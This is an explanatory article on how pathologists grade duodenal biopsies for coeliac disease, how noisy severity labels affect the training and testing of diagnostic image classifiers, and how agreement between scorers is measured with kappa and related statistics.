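# Expert severity grades as training labels for diagnostic AI in histopathology

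## Biopsies, severity grades and image classifiers

Histopathology is the study of disease in thin slices of tissue under a microscope. A doctor called a pathologist examines a biopsy (a small piece of tissue from a patient) and decides whether disease is present and, for many diseases, how severe it is. Pathologists record severity on scales of ordered steps, called grades. Digital scanners now turn glass slides into images, which researchers have used to build classifiers, computer programs that assign a diagnosis or grade to an image of tissue. Modern classifiers learn their rules from thousands of example images, each with a label, which is the diagnosis or grade on record for that image. Pathologists, and sometimes trained non-pathologists, provide these labels, and they often disagree about the same slide.

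Coeliac disease is an immune reaction to gluten that damages the small intestine in roughly one person in a hundred. Its severity scale, the Marsh score, runs from 0 for normal tissue to III for villous atrophy, the shortening or loss of the finger-like villi that line the intestine. A modified version splits III into IIIa, IIIb and IIIc. For MASH, an inflammatory fatty liver disease formerly named NASH, scorers grade fat and inflammation each from 0 to 3, swelling of liver cells from 0 to 2 and scarring from 0 to 4, according to the 2026 review *MASLD*. The Gleason system grades prostate cancer by how far the arrangement of its glands departs from normal, and pathologists now usually condense the result into five grade groups.

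### From the endoscope to the whole-slide image

An adult with suspected coeliac disease normally has a blood test for antibodies first. If the result or the symptoms warrant it, a doctor passes an endoscope, a flexible tube with a camera, through the mouth into the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine, and pinches off pieces of the lining with forceps. Shiha, Manza and colleagues (2025) used standard 2.8 mm forceps in *Duodenal Biopsies for Coeliac Disease*. One piece is not enough, because the damage is patchy. *The 2026 British Society of Gastroenterology guidelines on the diagnosis and management* (Penny, Shiha and colleagues, 2026) recommend at least four pieces from the second part of the duodenum and two from the bulb, the part nearest the stomach. They cite an American study of 132,352 patients in which doctors diagnosed coeliac disease in 1.8% of those who gave four or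 more pieces and 0.7% of those who gave fewer. Some of that gap may arise because doctors probably take more tissue when they expect to find disease.

The pieces usually go straight into a pot of formalin, a preservative, where they float loose. In the laboratory, technicians remove the water from the tissue, set it in a block of paraffin wax and shave the block into thin sections. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology diagnosis and analysis* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives their thickness as 4–5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). The technicians mount a section on glass and add two dyes: haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns the surrounding cell material pink. Pathologists abbreviate the pair to H&E.

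A scanner then converts the slide into a whole-slide image, often more than 100,000 pixels on each side. Jaeckle, Gillett and colleagues (2026), in *Generalisability of an adult-trained AI model to paediatric coeliac disease diagnosis*, scanned their training slides at about a quarter of a micrometre per pixel, at which 100,000 pixels span about 2.5 cm of glass. Such an image is too big for a classifier to process at once, so their software first cut it into patches of 256 by 256 pixels at a lower magnification, each covering an area of tissue about a quarter of a millimetre across.

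Every stage of preparation affects the image. Dye batches, staining protocols and scanners all shift the colours, so developers commonly apply a colour correction called stain normalisation to make slides from different laboratories look more alike. Colour correction cannot fix a badly angled cut. Technicians have to cut at right angles to the surface of the lining so that the villi, and the crypts (the small pits between them), appear lengthwise, but they cannot always do this with loose fragments a few millimetres across.

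### Ordered grades, continuous damage

In celiac disease, gluten damages the duodenum gradually. Immune cells gather among the surface cells, the crypts deepen and the villi shrink, with no natural break separating one grade from the next. Taavela, Koskinen and colleagues (2013), in *Validation of Morphometric Analyses of Small-Intestinal Biopsy Readouts in Celiac Disease*, measured the ratio of villus height to crypt depth in 81 properly cut specimens, which a colleague had chosen to range from healthy to severely damaged, and found values from 0.01 to 3.23. Al‐Toma, Zingone and colleagues (2025) write in *European Society for the Study of Coeliac Disease 2025 Updated Guidelines* that Marsh staging "compresses a biological continuum" into discrete stages.

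Al-Toma and colleagues take a ratio below 2 as a sign of villous atrophy. When two trained readers in the Taavela study measured the same specimens, the standard deviation of the difference between them was 0.227, so the usual margin of error, twice that figure, was about 0.45. A biopsy that one reader measures at 1.9 may well measure 2.1 for the other, above the cut-off, without either having made a mistake. Better training and finer instruments reduce this uncertainty but cannot eliminate it, because any cut-off on a continuous quantity has cases close to it.

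Grading also discards information. In *Histological, immunohistochemical and mRNA gene expression responses in coeliac disease patients* (2019), fifteen patients with coeliac disease had biopsies before and after eating gluten. The villus-to-crypt ratio fell by at least 0.4, a clinically significant amount, in all fifteen. On the Marsh scale, twelve worsened by two or more steps, two worsened by one, and one did not change. Two steps may be a stricter threshold than a fall of 0.4, so this comparison may understate the Marsh scale's sensitivity, but the scale clearly lost information about the patient whose grade stayed the same while the ratio fell. The researchers also had to revise their table for converting ratios into grades because their unusual fixative shrank the villi, which can change a biopsy's grade.

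Doctors accept discrete grades because treatment decisions are also discrete. A patient either starts a gluten-free diet or does not. Problems arise when reviewers cannot record uncertainty. *Retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* (2025), the protocol for a prostate biopsy study, describes reviewers who had to mark a particular growth pattern as present or absent, with no option for "equivocal". When the classifier and a reviewer disagree on an ambiguous sample, the analysis counts an error.

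### The tissue, the correct grade and the recorded label

The state of a patient's intestinal tissue, the correct grade and the label recorded in the classifier's training file may not match. The correct grade is the one a scorer would reach by properly applying the scale's rules to an adequate slide. The recorded label is whatever grade someone entered.

Taavela and colleagues cut one block of tissue twice, once at a slant and once at right angles to the surface, and showed both sections to five pathologists who did not know that they came from the same block. All five graded the slanted section as Marsh 0–I (normally shaped villi) and the perpendicular section as Marsh III (villous atrophy). (The article gives the subtypes inconsistently, as IIIa–IIIb in the text and IIIb or IIIc in a caption.) A computer model of the lining accounts for the difference, because low, merged ridges of damaged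 tissue look like tall villi when cut at a slant. Crypts in such a section appear as circles instead of long tubes, and a scorer who sees this should ask for a new cut instead of giving a grade.

The tissue was the same throughout and its correct grade was III, but a label based on the first section would have been 0 or I. All five scorers agreed on that lower reading, so agreement among scorers does not guarantee that they are right. The same thing happens outside experiments. Taavela and colleagues also describe a patient whose biopsy a hospital pathologist had reported as normal. The doctors still suspected coeliac disease and asked for a second look. Technicians tilted and recut the block, and the villous atrophy was then plain. A dataset built from the first report would have labelled this diseased patient "normal", with an image that did look normal.

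A correct grade can also mislead. If the forceps sample a healthy spot in a patchy duodenum, Marsh 0 is the right grade for the slide but misdescribes the patient. Many labels record the patient's diagnosis rather than a grade of the slide. Jaeckle and colleagues trained their classifier on final diagnoses, coeliac or not, taken from pathology reports, and used blood tests and a second pathologist where a report was unclear. For the children from Edinburgh in their test set, gastroenterologists and pathologists had agreed on the diagnosis together, and in eight cases it differed from the original reading of the slide. Those eight labels may well describe the child more accurately than they describe the slide.

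### Training and testing a classifier

Supervised training means adjusting a classifier until its outputs match the labels on a set of example images. The classifier is a long calculation, typically with millions of adjustable numbers. For each training image, it outputs a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability of disease, and a formula turns the mismatch between output and label into a penalty. Jaeckle, Denholm and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Achieves Pathologist-Level Coeliac Disease Diagnosis*, used a standard formula, binary cross-entropy. If the output is p, the penalty is −ln(p) when the label is "coeliac" and −ln(1 − p) when it is "not coeliac". For an image labelled "coeliac", an output of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11, and an output of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.30. The training program then shifts every adjustable number slightly in the direction that reduces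 the penalty and moves on to the next image. Their classifier went through its training slides, which came from four hospitals, twenty times.

The formula compares the classifier's output with the label, not with the tissue itself. If a slide shows coeliac disease but is labelled "not coeliac", a classifier that gives coeliac disease a probability of 0.9 incurs the penalty of 2.30, and the next adjustment pushes it away from the right answer.

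A classifier can fit its training images by learning their accidental quirks, so researchers test it on images it was not trained on. Javed, Juyal and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Machine Learning Model Evaluation in Pathology*, add that images from one patient must not appear in both the training and test sets, and that test images should come from a different hospital, because testing on slides from the same source inflates the result. Jaeckle and colleagues (2026) met both conditions by training on images from 8,421 adults at five British hospitals and testing on images from 708 children at two others. Of these children, 86 had coeliac disease according to the reference labels used for testing.

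Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the classifier gets right, here 96.2% of the children. Even a useless classifier can have high accuracy when the disease is uncommon. A program that answered "no" for every child would have scored 87.9%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the classifier finds. It found 69 of the 86 children with coeliac disease (80.2%) and missed 17. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the classifier clears. It cleared 612 of the 622 children without coeliac disease (98.4%) and raised 10 false alarms.

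Those counts depend on the probability threshold, which the researchers had fixed in advance at 50%. A lower threshold finds more disease but causes more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher output than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing would give 50%. The classifier had an area under the curve of 98.8%, so it ranked the children almost perfectly even though it missed a fifth of the coeliac cases at the 50% threshold. All 17 missed children had outputs between 10% and 50%.

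A classifier is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so that about 30% of the patients it assigns a 30% probability have the disease. Jaeckle and colleagues sorted the outputs into ten bands, compared prediction with outcome in each and found an average gap of 3 percentage points. Most of the children had outputs near zero, so the average mostly reflects easy cases. The paper also reports no errors among the 467 children with outputs below 2% or of at least 85%. This is reassuring about the healthy children but less so about the sick ones, because only 12 of the 467 had coeliac disease, so the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 75.8% to 100%.

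All these measures count agreement with the reference label. Machine-learning papers often call that label the "ground truth", a term for data that people assume to be correct, as *Simplified Artificial Intelligence Terminology for Pathologists* (2025) explains. This assumption can affect how accurate a classifier appears. In *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* (2026), a classifier flagged all 109 prostate slides that two specialists had labelled malignant and agreed with them on 38 of the 41 they had labelled benign. The consensus of eleven other pathologists was that two of the 109 were benign. The two specialists are probably right, since both slides contained small areas of low-grade cancer that are easy to overlook. But if the eleven were right, the classifier raised five false alarms instead of three, even though its sensitivity would still be perfect.

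### What a wrong label can cost a patient

Under the British guidelines, a positive blood test with Marsh II or III is enough to diagnose coeliac disease, for which Penny and colleagues recommend a lifelong gluten-free diet. A positive blood test with Marsh 0 or I leads at most to a diagnosis of "potential" coeliac disease, and the patient may go on eating gluten and return for repeat tests. The step from Marsh I to Marsh II can therefore decide the treatment, whereas Al‐Toma and colleagues conclude that the split between IIIa, IIIb and IIIc has little influence on it.

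A missed diagnosis leaves coeliac disease untreated, which raises the risk of lymphoma and of cancer of the small intestine. A patient wrongly diagnosed with coeliac disease follows a demanding diet unnecessarily, and the real cause of the damage, perhaps a parasite or a medicine, may go unnoticed.

If the scorers who label a training set habitually write Marsh I where the rules give Marsh II, a classifier trained on their labels can repeat the error on every biopsy it reads, in every hospital that installs it. A single pathologist with the same habit affects only his or her own patients, and a colleague who grades differently may catch some of the mistakes. If the scorers also labelled the test set, the test will count the classifier's repeated errors as correct. Jaeckle, Denholm and colleagues name label accuracy as the main known limitation of their own classifier and of much other work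 on coeliac disease.

The biopsies that reach a classifier may also become harder to grade. Penny and colleagues now let symptomatic adults skip the biopsy when their antibody level is at least ten times the upper limit of normal. About 20–30% of adults with raised antibodies reach this threshold, and they almost always have clear damage. As more of them skip the biopsy, doubtful cases will make up a larger share of the remaining slides.

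## How a duodenal biopsy is given a Marsh grade

Pathologists base a Marsh grade on the height of the villi compared with the depth of the crypts, the size of the crypts, and the number of intraepithelial lymphocytes (IELs), which are immune cells lying among the surface cells of the villi. In coeliac disease, IELs often increase in number while the villi still look normal.

### Checking the tissue

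The scorer first checks that the slide is good enough to grade. Penny and colleagues expect at least three to five neighbouring villi that are parallel and visible from base to tip. If the section was cut at a slant, as in the Taavela experiment, the scorer should ask for a new one.

Poor sections occur even in research. Peña (2015), in *What is the best histopathological classification for celiac disease?*, cites a European study in which 29 of 271 biopsies (10.7%) were too poor to judge, mainly because of their orientation. Villanacci, Ciacci and colleagues (2020), in *Histopathology of Celiac Disease*, recommend laying each fresh piece on a cellulose acetate filter, which keeps it the right way up during preparation. The method needs motivated endoscopy staff, and they acknowledge that no such method has been widely validated. Penny and colleagues report that, in their experience, pathology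 reports seldom mention the number, site or quality of the pieces. Researchers who take training labels from old reports therefore often cannot tell whether a Marsh 0 describes healthy villi or a badly cut section.

### Comparing villi with crypts

In a healthy duodenum the villi are at least three times as tall as the crypts are deep. *CeliacNet* (Sali, Ehsan and colleagues, 2019), a paper on an early classifier of Marsh grades, gives a normal ratio of villus height to crypt depth between 3:1 and 5:1. The ratio falls when villi shorten or crypts deepen. Most pathologists judge it by eye, because measuring every biopsy takes too long for routine work.

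Experts disagree about how low the ratio must fall before it counts as villous atrophy. Al‐Toma and colleagues use 2:1 and note that patients on a gluten-free diet typically have ratios above 3:1. The Corazza-Villanacci scale, a simpler alternative to the Marsh score, uses 3:1. A biopsy with a ratio of 2.5:1 is therefore atrophic on the Corazza-Villanacci scale but not by Al‐Toma and colleagues' threshold. The modified Marsh score has no numerical threshold and describes atrophy only as mild, marked or complete.

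### Counting IELs

The scorer counts the lymphocytes among the surface cells and reports the number per 100 surface cells. Villanacci and colleagues count at the tips and along the sides of the villi. *Pathologist-trained machine learning classifiers developed to quantitate celiac disease features* (Gruver, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes the modified Marsh score, under which the scorer counts in the most inflamed areas. This will tend to give a higher number from the same slide.

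Four different cut-offs for a raised count are in circulation:

- **20 per 100:** the 2015 update of Marsh's own scale, as Peña tabulates it.
- **25 per 100:** Penny and colleagues, and the Corazza-Villanacci scale.
- **30 per 100:** Sali and colleagues.
- **40 per 100:** Gruver and colleagues, who call it the only numerically defined feature of the modified Marsh score.

Ghanghoria and colleagues (2026), in *A retrospective analysis of interobserver variability in 356 cases*, use a cut-off of 30 for the duodenum and 40 for the jejunum, the next stretch of the small intestine. This fits Peña's explanation that the figure of 40 probably came from jejunal biopsies, which doctors used to take with a capsule instead of an endoscope. The best-supported cut-off for a duodenal biopsy is 25, based on a consensus cited by Villanacci and colleagues that it best separates coeliac from normal tissue,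 although their summary table gives 30.

Marsh doubts that any cut-off is natural. In *Coeliac disease, mucosal change and IEL* (2016), he compares IEL counts to blood pressure, which also varies without a gap between normal and abnormal. He adds that the usual method overestimates IELs by up to a factor of two, because a thin section misses nearly half of the surface-cell nuclei. The count per 100 surface cells can rise while IELs are disappearing, because a flattening lining loses surface cells faster than it loses IELs. Marsh preferred to measure cells against a fixed area of the thin muscle layer under the lining. An overestimate matters little if the cut-off comes from counts made in the same way, but it makes counts from different laboratories hard to compare.

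### Assigning the grade

Finally, the scorer judges whether the crypts are normal or enlarged, again without a numerical threshold. The table combines the criteria from Ghanghoria et al. and Peña.

| Modified Marsh | IELs | Crypts | Villi | Corazza-Villanacci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Normal | Normal | Normal | No grade |
| I | Raised | Normal | Normal | A |
| II | Raised | Enlarged | Normal | A |
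| IIIa | Raised | Enlarged | Mild atrophy | B1 |
| IIIb | Raised | Enlarged | Marked atrophy | B1 |
| IIIc | Raised | Enlarged | Absent | B2 |
| IV | Raised | Shrunken | Absent | No grade |

Penny and colleagues describe true Marsh II as rare, and Sali and colleagues had no example of it among 336 images. They explain that patients usually pass quickly from Marsh I to IIIa. Pathologists also seldom use Marsh IV now.

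### From Marsh's stages to simpler grades

For about forty years, doctors thought that gluten affected the intestine only by flattening its lining. In 1992 Marsh, a physician who researched coeliac disease, arranged the milder changes that others had reported into a sequence leading to a flat lining. He meant the sequence to describe how the damage develops, and he later wrote that he had never expected it to become the cornerstone of diagnosis. His research relied on computerised measurement, which hospital laboratories did not adopt.

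Oberhuber, Granditsch and Vogelsang turned the sequence into a standard reporting scheme for pathologists in *The histopathology of coeliac disease* (1999). Their scheme splits Marsh III by degree of atrophy, as Rostami and colleagues had done in 1998.

In 2005, Corazza and Villanacci reduced the number of grades by merging Marsh I and II into grade A and Marsh IIIa and IIIb into grade B1, and kept completely flat tissue as B2. In the comparison Peña cites, pathologists agreed more on this scale than on the Marsh scale, with an average kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.55 against 0.35. Villanacci (2015), in a letter also titled *What is the best histopathological classification for celiac disease?*, then proposed just two categories, with and without atrophy, arguing that gastroenterologists have no use for degrees of atrophy.

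Corazza-Villanacci grade A combines Marsh I and Marsh II, although the difference between them can decide the treatment. A classifier trained only on Corazza-Villanacci labels cannot learn to tell them apart. Marsh also objects to losing his second stage because the crypts double in volume there and the tissue begins to swell. However, few patients are at Marsh II at any one time, so the loss probably affects few biopsies.

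### The dispute over IIIa, IIIb and IIIc

Marsh, Johnson and Rostami (2015) rejected the split of Marsh III in *Mucosal histopathology in celiac disease*. They looked at flat tissue with a scanning electron microscope, which shows the whole surface instead of a thin slice, and found no villi. They saw pits up to 200 micrometres wide, each with several crypts opening into it and a raised collar of cells around the rim. In a thin section, a collar looks like a short villus. On this account, a scorer who writes IIIa or IIIb has mistaken collars for the remains of villi.

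One of Marsh and colleagues' specimens came from a patient who had avoided gluten for five months. Two collars had joined into a ridge, and a drawing shows that a cut along the ridge would look flat while a cut through a pit would seem to contain villi, so the grade would depend on where the blade passed. They also complained that the 1999 paper never defined "mild" or "marked" atrophy and illustrated them with twisted specimens.

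Oberhuber and Vogelsang (2015), in *Reply to: Mucosal histopathology in celiac disease*, pointed out that the electron microscope images came from two IIIc lesions, which could not show whether IIIa and IIIb exist. They argued that pathologists read several consecutive sections of a biopsy, so an experienced one would not be misled by a collar. They also thought normal villi could not become flat without passing through intermediate stages. In *Rebutting Oberhuber- Again* (2015), Marsh and colleagues answered that they had never met a pathologist with time to study serial sections to settle a subtype. They proposed that neighbouring villi widen and merge into broad plateaux as they flatten, leaving no withered villi.

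The images are too few to settle the matter, as Srivastava (2015) points out in *Oberhuber versus Marsh*, which calls for a large series of biopsies examined by both methods. Another weakness of the rebuttal is that Marsh and colleagues could not find tissue between Marsh II and III and looked at healing tissue instead, though damage need not follow the same route as repair. Srivastava still thinks the subtypes are of little clinical use and advises undecided pathologists to use the Corazza-Villanacci scale.

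Some of the better evidence for the split comes from a 1999 study by Rostami, who co-wrote the rebuttal. In that study, which Peña cites, patients with IIIa and IIIb differed from those with IIIc in how often they had coeliac antibodies. If the subtypes depended only on the angle of the cut, they should not correlate with a blood test. However, the study relied on an expert pathologist who applied his own criteria consistently, so it does not show that two pathologists would assign the same subtypes. Al‐Toma and colleagues suggest the subtypes may be useful in follow-up, because patients who start at IIIc are more likely to heal incompletely. *Evolutionary Developments in Interpreting the Gluten-Induced Mucosal Celiac Lesion* lists evidence against the split, namely that IEL types are equally common in all three subtypes, although their density ought to rise as the damage worsens.

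Pathologists can differ in how they assign the subtypes. In a study by Ghanghoria and colleagues, two pathologists independently graded 356 biopsies and placed almost the same number in Marsh III (309 and 308). However, one assigned IIIa to 128 biopsies and IIIb to 80, while the other assigned IIIa to 101 and IIIb to 100.

The same study shows that converting labels from one scale to the other is unsafe. A completely flat biopsy should be IIIc or IV on the Marsh scale and B2 on the Corazza-Villanacci scale. The first pathologist graded 108 biopsies as IIIc or IV but 132 as B2, so the same person judged at least 24 biopsies to be completely flat on the Corazza-Villanacci scale but not on the Marsh scale.

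### Why grades go wrong

Errors can come from taking too few pieces as well as from slanted sections. Penny and colleagues cite a British study of 1,423 patients with suspected coeliac disease, in which doctors diagnosed it in 10.1% of those who had at least four pieces taken and 4.6% of those who had fewer. In that study and the American one described earlier, doctors took the recommended four pieces in only 35–40% of cases.

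The biopsy site also affects the grade. Villi in the bulb are naturally shorter because glands lie beneath them, and stomach acid can inflame the lining there. A healthy bulb may therefore look like mild atrophy to a scorer who applies the standard for the distal duodenum. Omitting the bulb would miss the damage that is sometimes confined to it. Penny and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which bulb biopsies increased the number of diagnoses by 8%, and they suggest separate pots for the two sites. If all the pieces share a pot, neither the scorer nor anyone who later uses the label can be sure which site each piece came from.

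Staining matters most when the villi look normal, because the IEL count alone then separates Marsh 0 from Marsh I. On an H&E slide the scorer has to recognise lymphocytes by their appearance, whereas a stain for CD3, a protein on T lymphocytes, marks them directly. Al‐Toma and colleagues consider H&E adequate for most cases and CD3 more precise for borderline ones, while Villanacci and colleagues strongly advise CD3 whenever there is no atrophy. A missing CD3 stain is therefore most likely to affect labels at the mild end of the scale.

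A gluten-free diet can also hide the disease, because the lining heals and a biopsy may then be graded Marsh 0. Penny and colleagues ask patients who have already given up gluten to eat 3–6 g a day for at least six weeks before testing.

Other diseases and some medicines can produce the same changes. IELs increase with *Helicobacter pylori* infection of the stomach, the parasite *Giardia*, some medicines and autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. Srivastava notes that most biopsies with normal villi and raised IELs turn out not to be coeliac disease. Olmesartan, a blood-pressure medicine, can cause villous atrophy. When it does, Marsh III may be the correct grade, but a researcher who converts that grade into "coeliac disease" creates a wrong label. Villanacci and colleagues advise pathologists to list what they see and leave the words "coeliac disease" out of the report.

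### One borderline biopsy on two scales

In an invented example, a patient has four distal pieces, two of them well cut. The villi average 405 micrometres and the crypts 150, a ratio of 2.7. There are 28 IELs per 100 surface cells, and the crypts look slightly long. Two scorers agree on all these findings.

Scorers may disagree on a biopsy with between 25 and 30 IELs per 100 enterocytes and a villus-to-crypt ratio between 2:1 and 3:1. One who uses an IEL cut-off of 30 and counts villi as atrophic only below 2:1 would find both normal and grade the biopsy Marsh 0. Another who uses a cut-off of 25 and counts any ratio below 3:1 as mild atrophy would grade it IIIa. A third who combines the cut-off of 25 with the 2:1 threshold would choose I or II, depending on whether the scorer judges the crypts to be enlarged. Of these grades, only II and IIIa would put a patient with positive antibodies on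 a lifelong gluten-free diet.

On the Corazza-Villanacci scale, the first two scorers would both write B1, because the scale fixes the cut-offs at 25 for the IEL count and 3:1 for the villus-to-crypt ratio. They could still disagree if each measured the ratio independently, since the margin of error in the Taavela study would allow one to measure 2.7 and the other 3.1. A ratio of 3.1 gives grade A, from which the doctor can't tell whether the patient is at Marsh I or Marsh II.

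### Measuring the same features by machine

Gruver and colleagues tested whether software could measure what scorers estimate. They collected 116 biopsies from coeliac patients and controls at one American university hospital and stained them for CD3. Pathologists marked 892 areas on ten of the slides to train a commercial program to distinguish villus surface, crypts and the supporting tissue beneath the surface. A specialist graded all the biopsies without seeing the program's results.

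The measurements changed with Marsh grade. The median count of intraepithelial lymphocytes per 100 surface cells was 13.4 in Marsh 0 and 41.9 in Marsh I–III. The median ratio of villus surface area to supporting tissue area, a stand-in for villus height, was 0.81 in Marsh 0–II and 0.29 in Marsh III. The ratio of crypt area to villus surface area rose from 0.59 in Marsh 0–I to 1.64 in Marsh II–III.

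The researchers then fitted a formula to combine the three:

Score = 0.872 − 1.03V + 0.20C + 3.92L

V is the villus ratio, C is the crypt ratio, and L is the IEL count as a fraction. The median values for the healthier groups (0.81, 0.59 and 0.134) give a score of 0.68, and the medians for the damaged groups (0.29, 1.64 and 0.419) give 2.54. The formula accounted for 62% of the variation in the specialist's grades, and the crypt ratio contributed little.

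The program matched the specialist's individual grades much less well. When Gruver and colleagues rounded each of its scores to the nearest grade, the result matched the specialist's grade in only 33 of 116 biopsies (28%). Of the 37 biopsies the specialist graded IIIb, the program put four in IIIb and thirteen in Marsh II. The program and the specialist agreed far more often, in 99 of 116 biopsies (85%), on which side of the line between Marsh I and II a biopsy fell, which decides treatment. The sample contained only two biopsies of Marsh II and two of IIIc, so it provides little evidence about the program's accuracy on those grades.

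Gruver and colleagues also compared biopsies from 28 patients before and after a gluten-free diet. The score fell in all 27 patients whose Marsh grade improved. In the other patient, the grade stayed at IIIa while the score rose from 2.46 to 3.49. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had fitted the formula on the 67 biopsies from patients with more than one sample, which would include these pairs. They also counted any fall in the score as agreement, even for a biopsy graded IIIa that scored only 0.82 before the diet.

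A laboratory could not apply the usual IEL cut-offs directly to the program's counts. With a cut-off of 40, nearly half of the Marsh I–III biopsies would have had a normal count, since their median was 41.9. The program averages over the whole villus surface, whereas a scorer looks for the most inflamed areas, and Gruver and colleagues found one biopsy in which averaging produced an undercount. The program also could not recognise a slanted section, so a pathologist had to remove unsuitable tissue before measurement.

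## How agreement between scorers is measured, and how much there is

Researchers measure agreement by having two or more scorers grade the same slides without seeing each other's grades, then counting how often the grades match. They can report the result in several ways, and the choice can make agreement on the same slides look good or poor.

### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of slides to which both scorers gave the same grade:

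Po = slides with matching grades ÷ all slides

Some of these matches happen by chance. If two scorers each call 90% of the slides healthy but pick those slides at random, they will still match on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this. The calculation, as *Beyond kappa* gives it, needs the expected agreement, Pe. For each grade, multiply the share of slides that the first scorer puts in it by the share that the second scorer puts in it, then add up the products. Then

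Kappa = (Po − Pe) ÷ (1 − Pe)

The numerator of kappa is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means that the scorers matched on every slide, 0 means that they matched as often as chance predicts, and a negative value means that they matched less often. Many researchers translate kappa into words using bands that are only a convention. Ghanghoria and colleagues, for example, call 0.21–0.40 fair, 0.41–0.60 moderate, 0.61–0.80 good and anything higher very good.

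### The effect of case mix

If two scorers sort 100 slides into diseased and healthy and agree on 90, their kappa still depends on how common the disease is in the set.

| | Half called diseased | One in ten called diseased |
|---|---|---|
| Both say diseased | 45 | 5 |
| Both say healthy | 45 | 85 |
| Scorers differ | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Expected agreement | 50% | 82% |
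| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

The lower figure reflects real disagreement about which slides are diseased. In the right-hand column, 15 slides were called diseased by at least one scorer, but only five of them by both, which is reason to doubt the labels for diseased slides.

Kappa can fall when fewer slides show disease, even if the scorers are just as skilled. Suppose each scorer reads any slide correctly 95% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 90.5% of slides, however many show disease. If half the slides show disease, their kappa is 0.81. *Duodenal Biopsy Audit*, a count of the 6,245 duodenal biopsies that one Cambridge hospital received in 18 months, classed 73.8% as normal and 5.5% as active coeliac disease. If 5.5% of slides showed disease, the same two scorers would have a kappa of 0.47.

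In extreme cases, kappa can be negative even though the scorers agree on most slides. If two scorers grade 100 slides, both call the same 90 healthy, and each calls a different five diseased, they agree 90% of the time but have a kappa of −0.05. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* finds that in examples like this an alternative, the AC1 index, stays close to the percentage agreement. Some statisticians also argue that chance agreement should not be estimated from the overall frequency of each grade, an objection that *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* attributes to Gwet. Cohen's kappa is still the usual choice in pathology, so readers have to remember that it can be low when agreement is high.

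Kappa depends on the balance of classes, so *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that kappas from different studies cannot be compared reliably. Comparisons are much safer within one study, where the same scorers have read the same slides. Kappa also depends on the difficulty of the slides, so a researcher who leaves out doubtful biopsies will obtain a higher kappa from the same pathologists.

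### Near misses and weighted kappa

Cohen's kappa counts a disagreement between Marsh IIIa and IIIb as heavily as one between 0 and IIIc. Weighted kappa makes larger disagreements cost more:

Weighted kappa = 1 − (sum of w × O) ÷ (sum of w × E)

O is the number of slides with each combination of grades, E is the number expected by chance, and w is the penalty for that combination. With linear weights, the penalty is the number of steps between the two grades. With quadratic weights, it is the square of that number, so a disagreement of two steps carries four times the penalty of a disagreement of one.

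Arguelles-Grande, Tennyson and colleagues (2012), in *Variability in small bowel histopathology reporting between different pathology practice settings*, provide real grades to try this on. A specialist at Columbia University in New York re-read biopsies that outside pathologists had already reported. Both readings gave a subtype of Marsh III for 32 biopsies:

| Specialist's grade | Outside: IIIa | Outside: IIIb | Outside: IIIc |
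|---|---|---|---|
| IIIa | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| IIIb | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| IIIc | 3 | 3 | 11 |

The grades match for 21 of the 32 biopsies (66%), differ by one step for eight and differ by two steps for three. Linear weights assign a penalty of 1 for each step of difference, for a total of 8 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 14. The total expected by chance is 30.6, so weighted kappa is 1 − 14 ÷ 30.6 = 0.54. The same grades give 0.59 with quadratic weights and 0.48 with unweighted kappa, so a reported weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the weights are also stated.

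Weighting can also hide the disagreements that matter most. Kuwashiro, Takahashi and colleagues (2019), in *Discordant pathological diagnosis of non‐alcoholic fatty liver disease*, point out that one step on a liver scale, from no swollen cells to a few, can determine whether the patient is diagnosed with the inflammatory form of the disease. On the Marsh score, standard weights penalize a disagreement between I and II, which can change treatment, as much as one between IIIa and IIIb, which rarely does.

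### More than two scorers, and continuous measurements

Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, extends the idea to any fixed number of scorers per slide. The observed agreement is the share of scorer pairs that match on each slide, averaged over all slides. Six scorers form 15 pairs, and if four write IIIa and two write IIIb, seven of the 15 pairs match. The expected agreement comes from the overall share of each grade, and the formula is then the same as Cohen's. Fleiss' kappa ignores the order of the grades. Some researchers instead calculate Cohen's kappa for every pair of scorers and report the mean.

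For measurements such as the villus-to-crypt ratio, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variation in readings that comes from real differences between biopsies rather than from the people measuring them. Taavela and colleagues obtained 0.978 for two trained readers. As with kappa, the figure depends on the sample. Their specimens ranged from healthy to completely flat, so reading errors were small relative to the differences between specimens. If the specimens had varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in the true ratio instead of roughly 1.1, the same errors would have given a figure of about 0.78.

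The intraclass correlation has more than one form. If one reader always measures 0.3 higher than another, a "consistency" correlation ignores the gap, while an "absolute agreement" correlation counts it. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, because a consistency figure well above the absolute one indicates a systematic difference between readers.

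### Agreement with oneself, and with the truth

Researchers can also ask a scorer to grade the same slides again after the scorer has had time to forget them. This measures the scorer's own consistency, usually called intra-observer agreement, as opposed to inter-observer agreement between different people.

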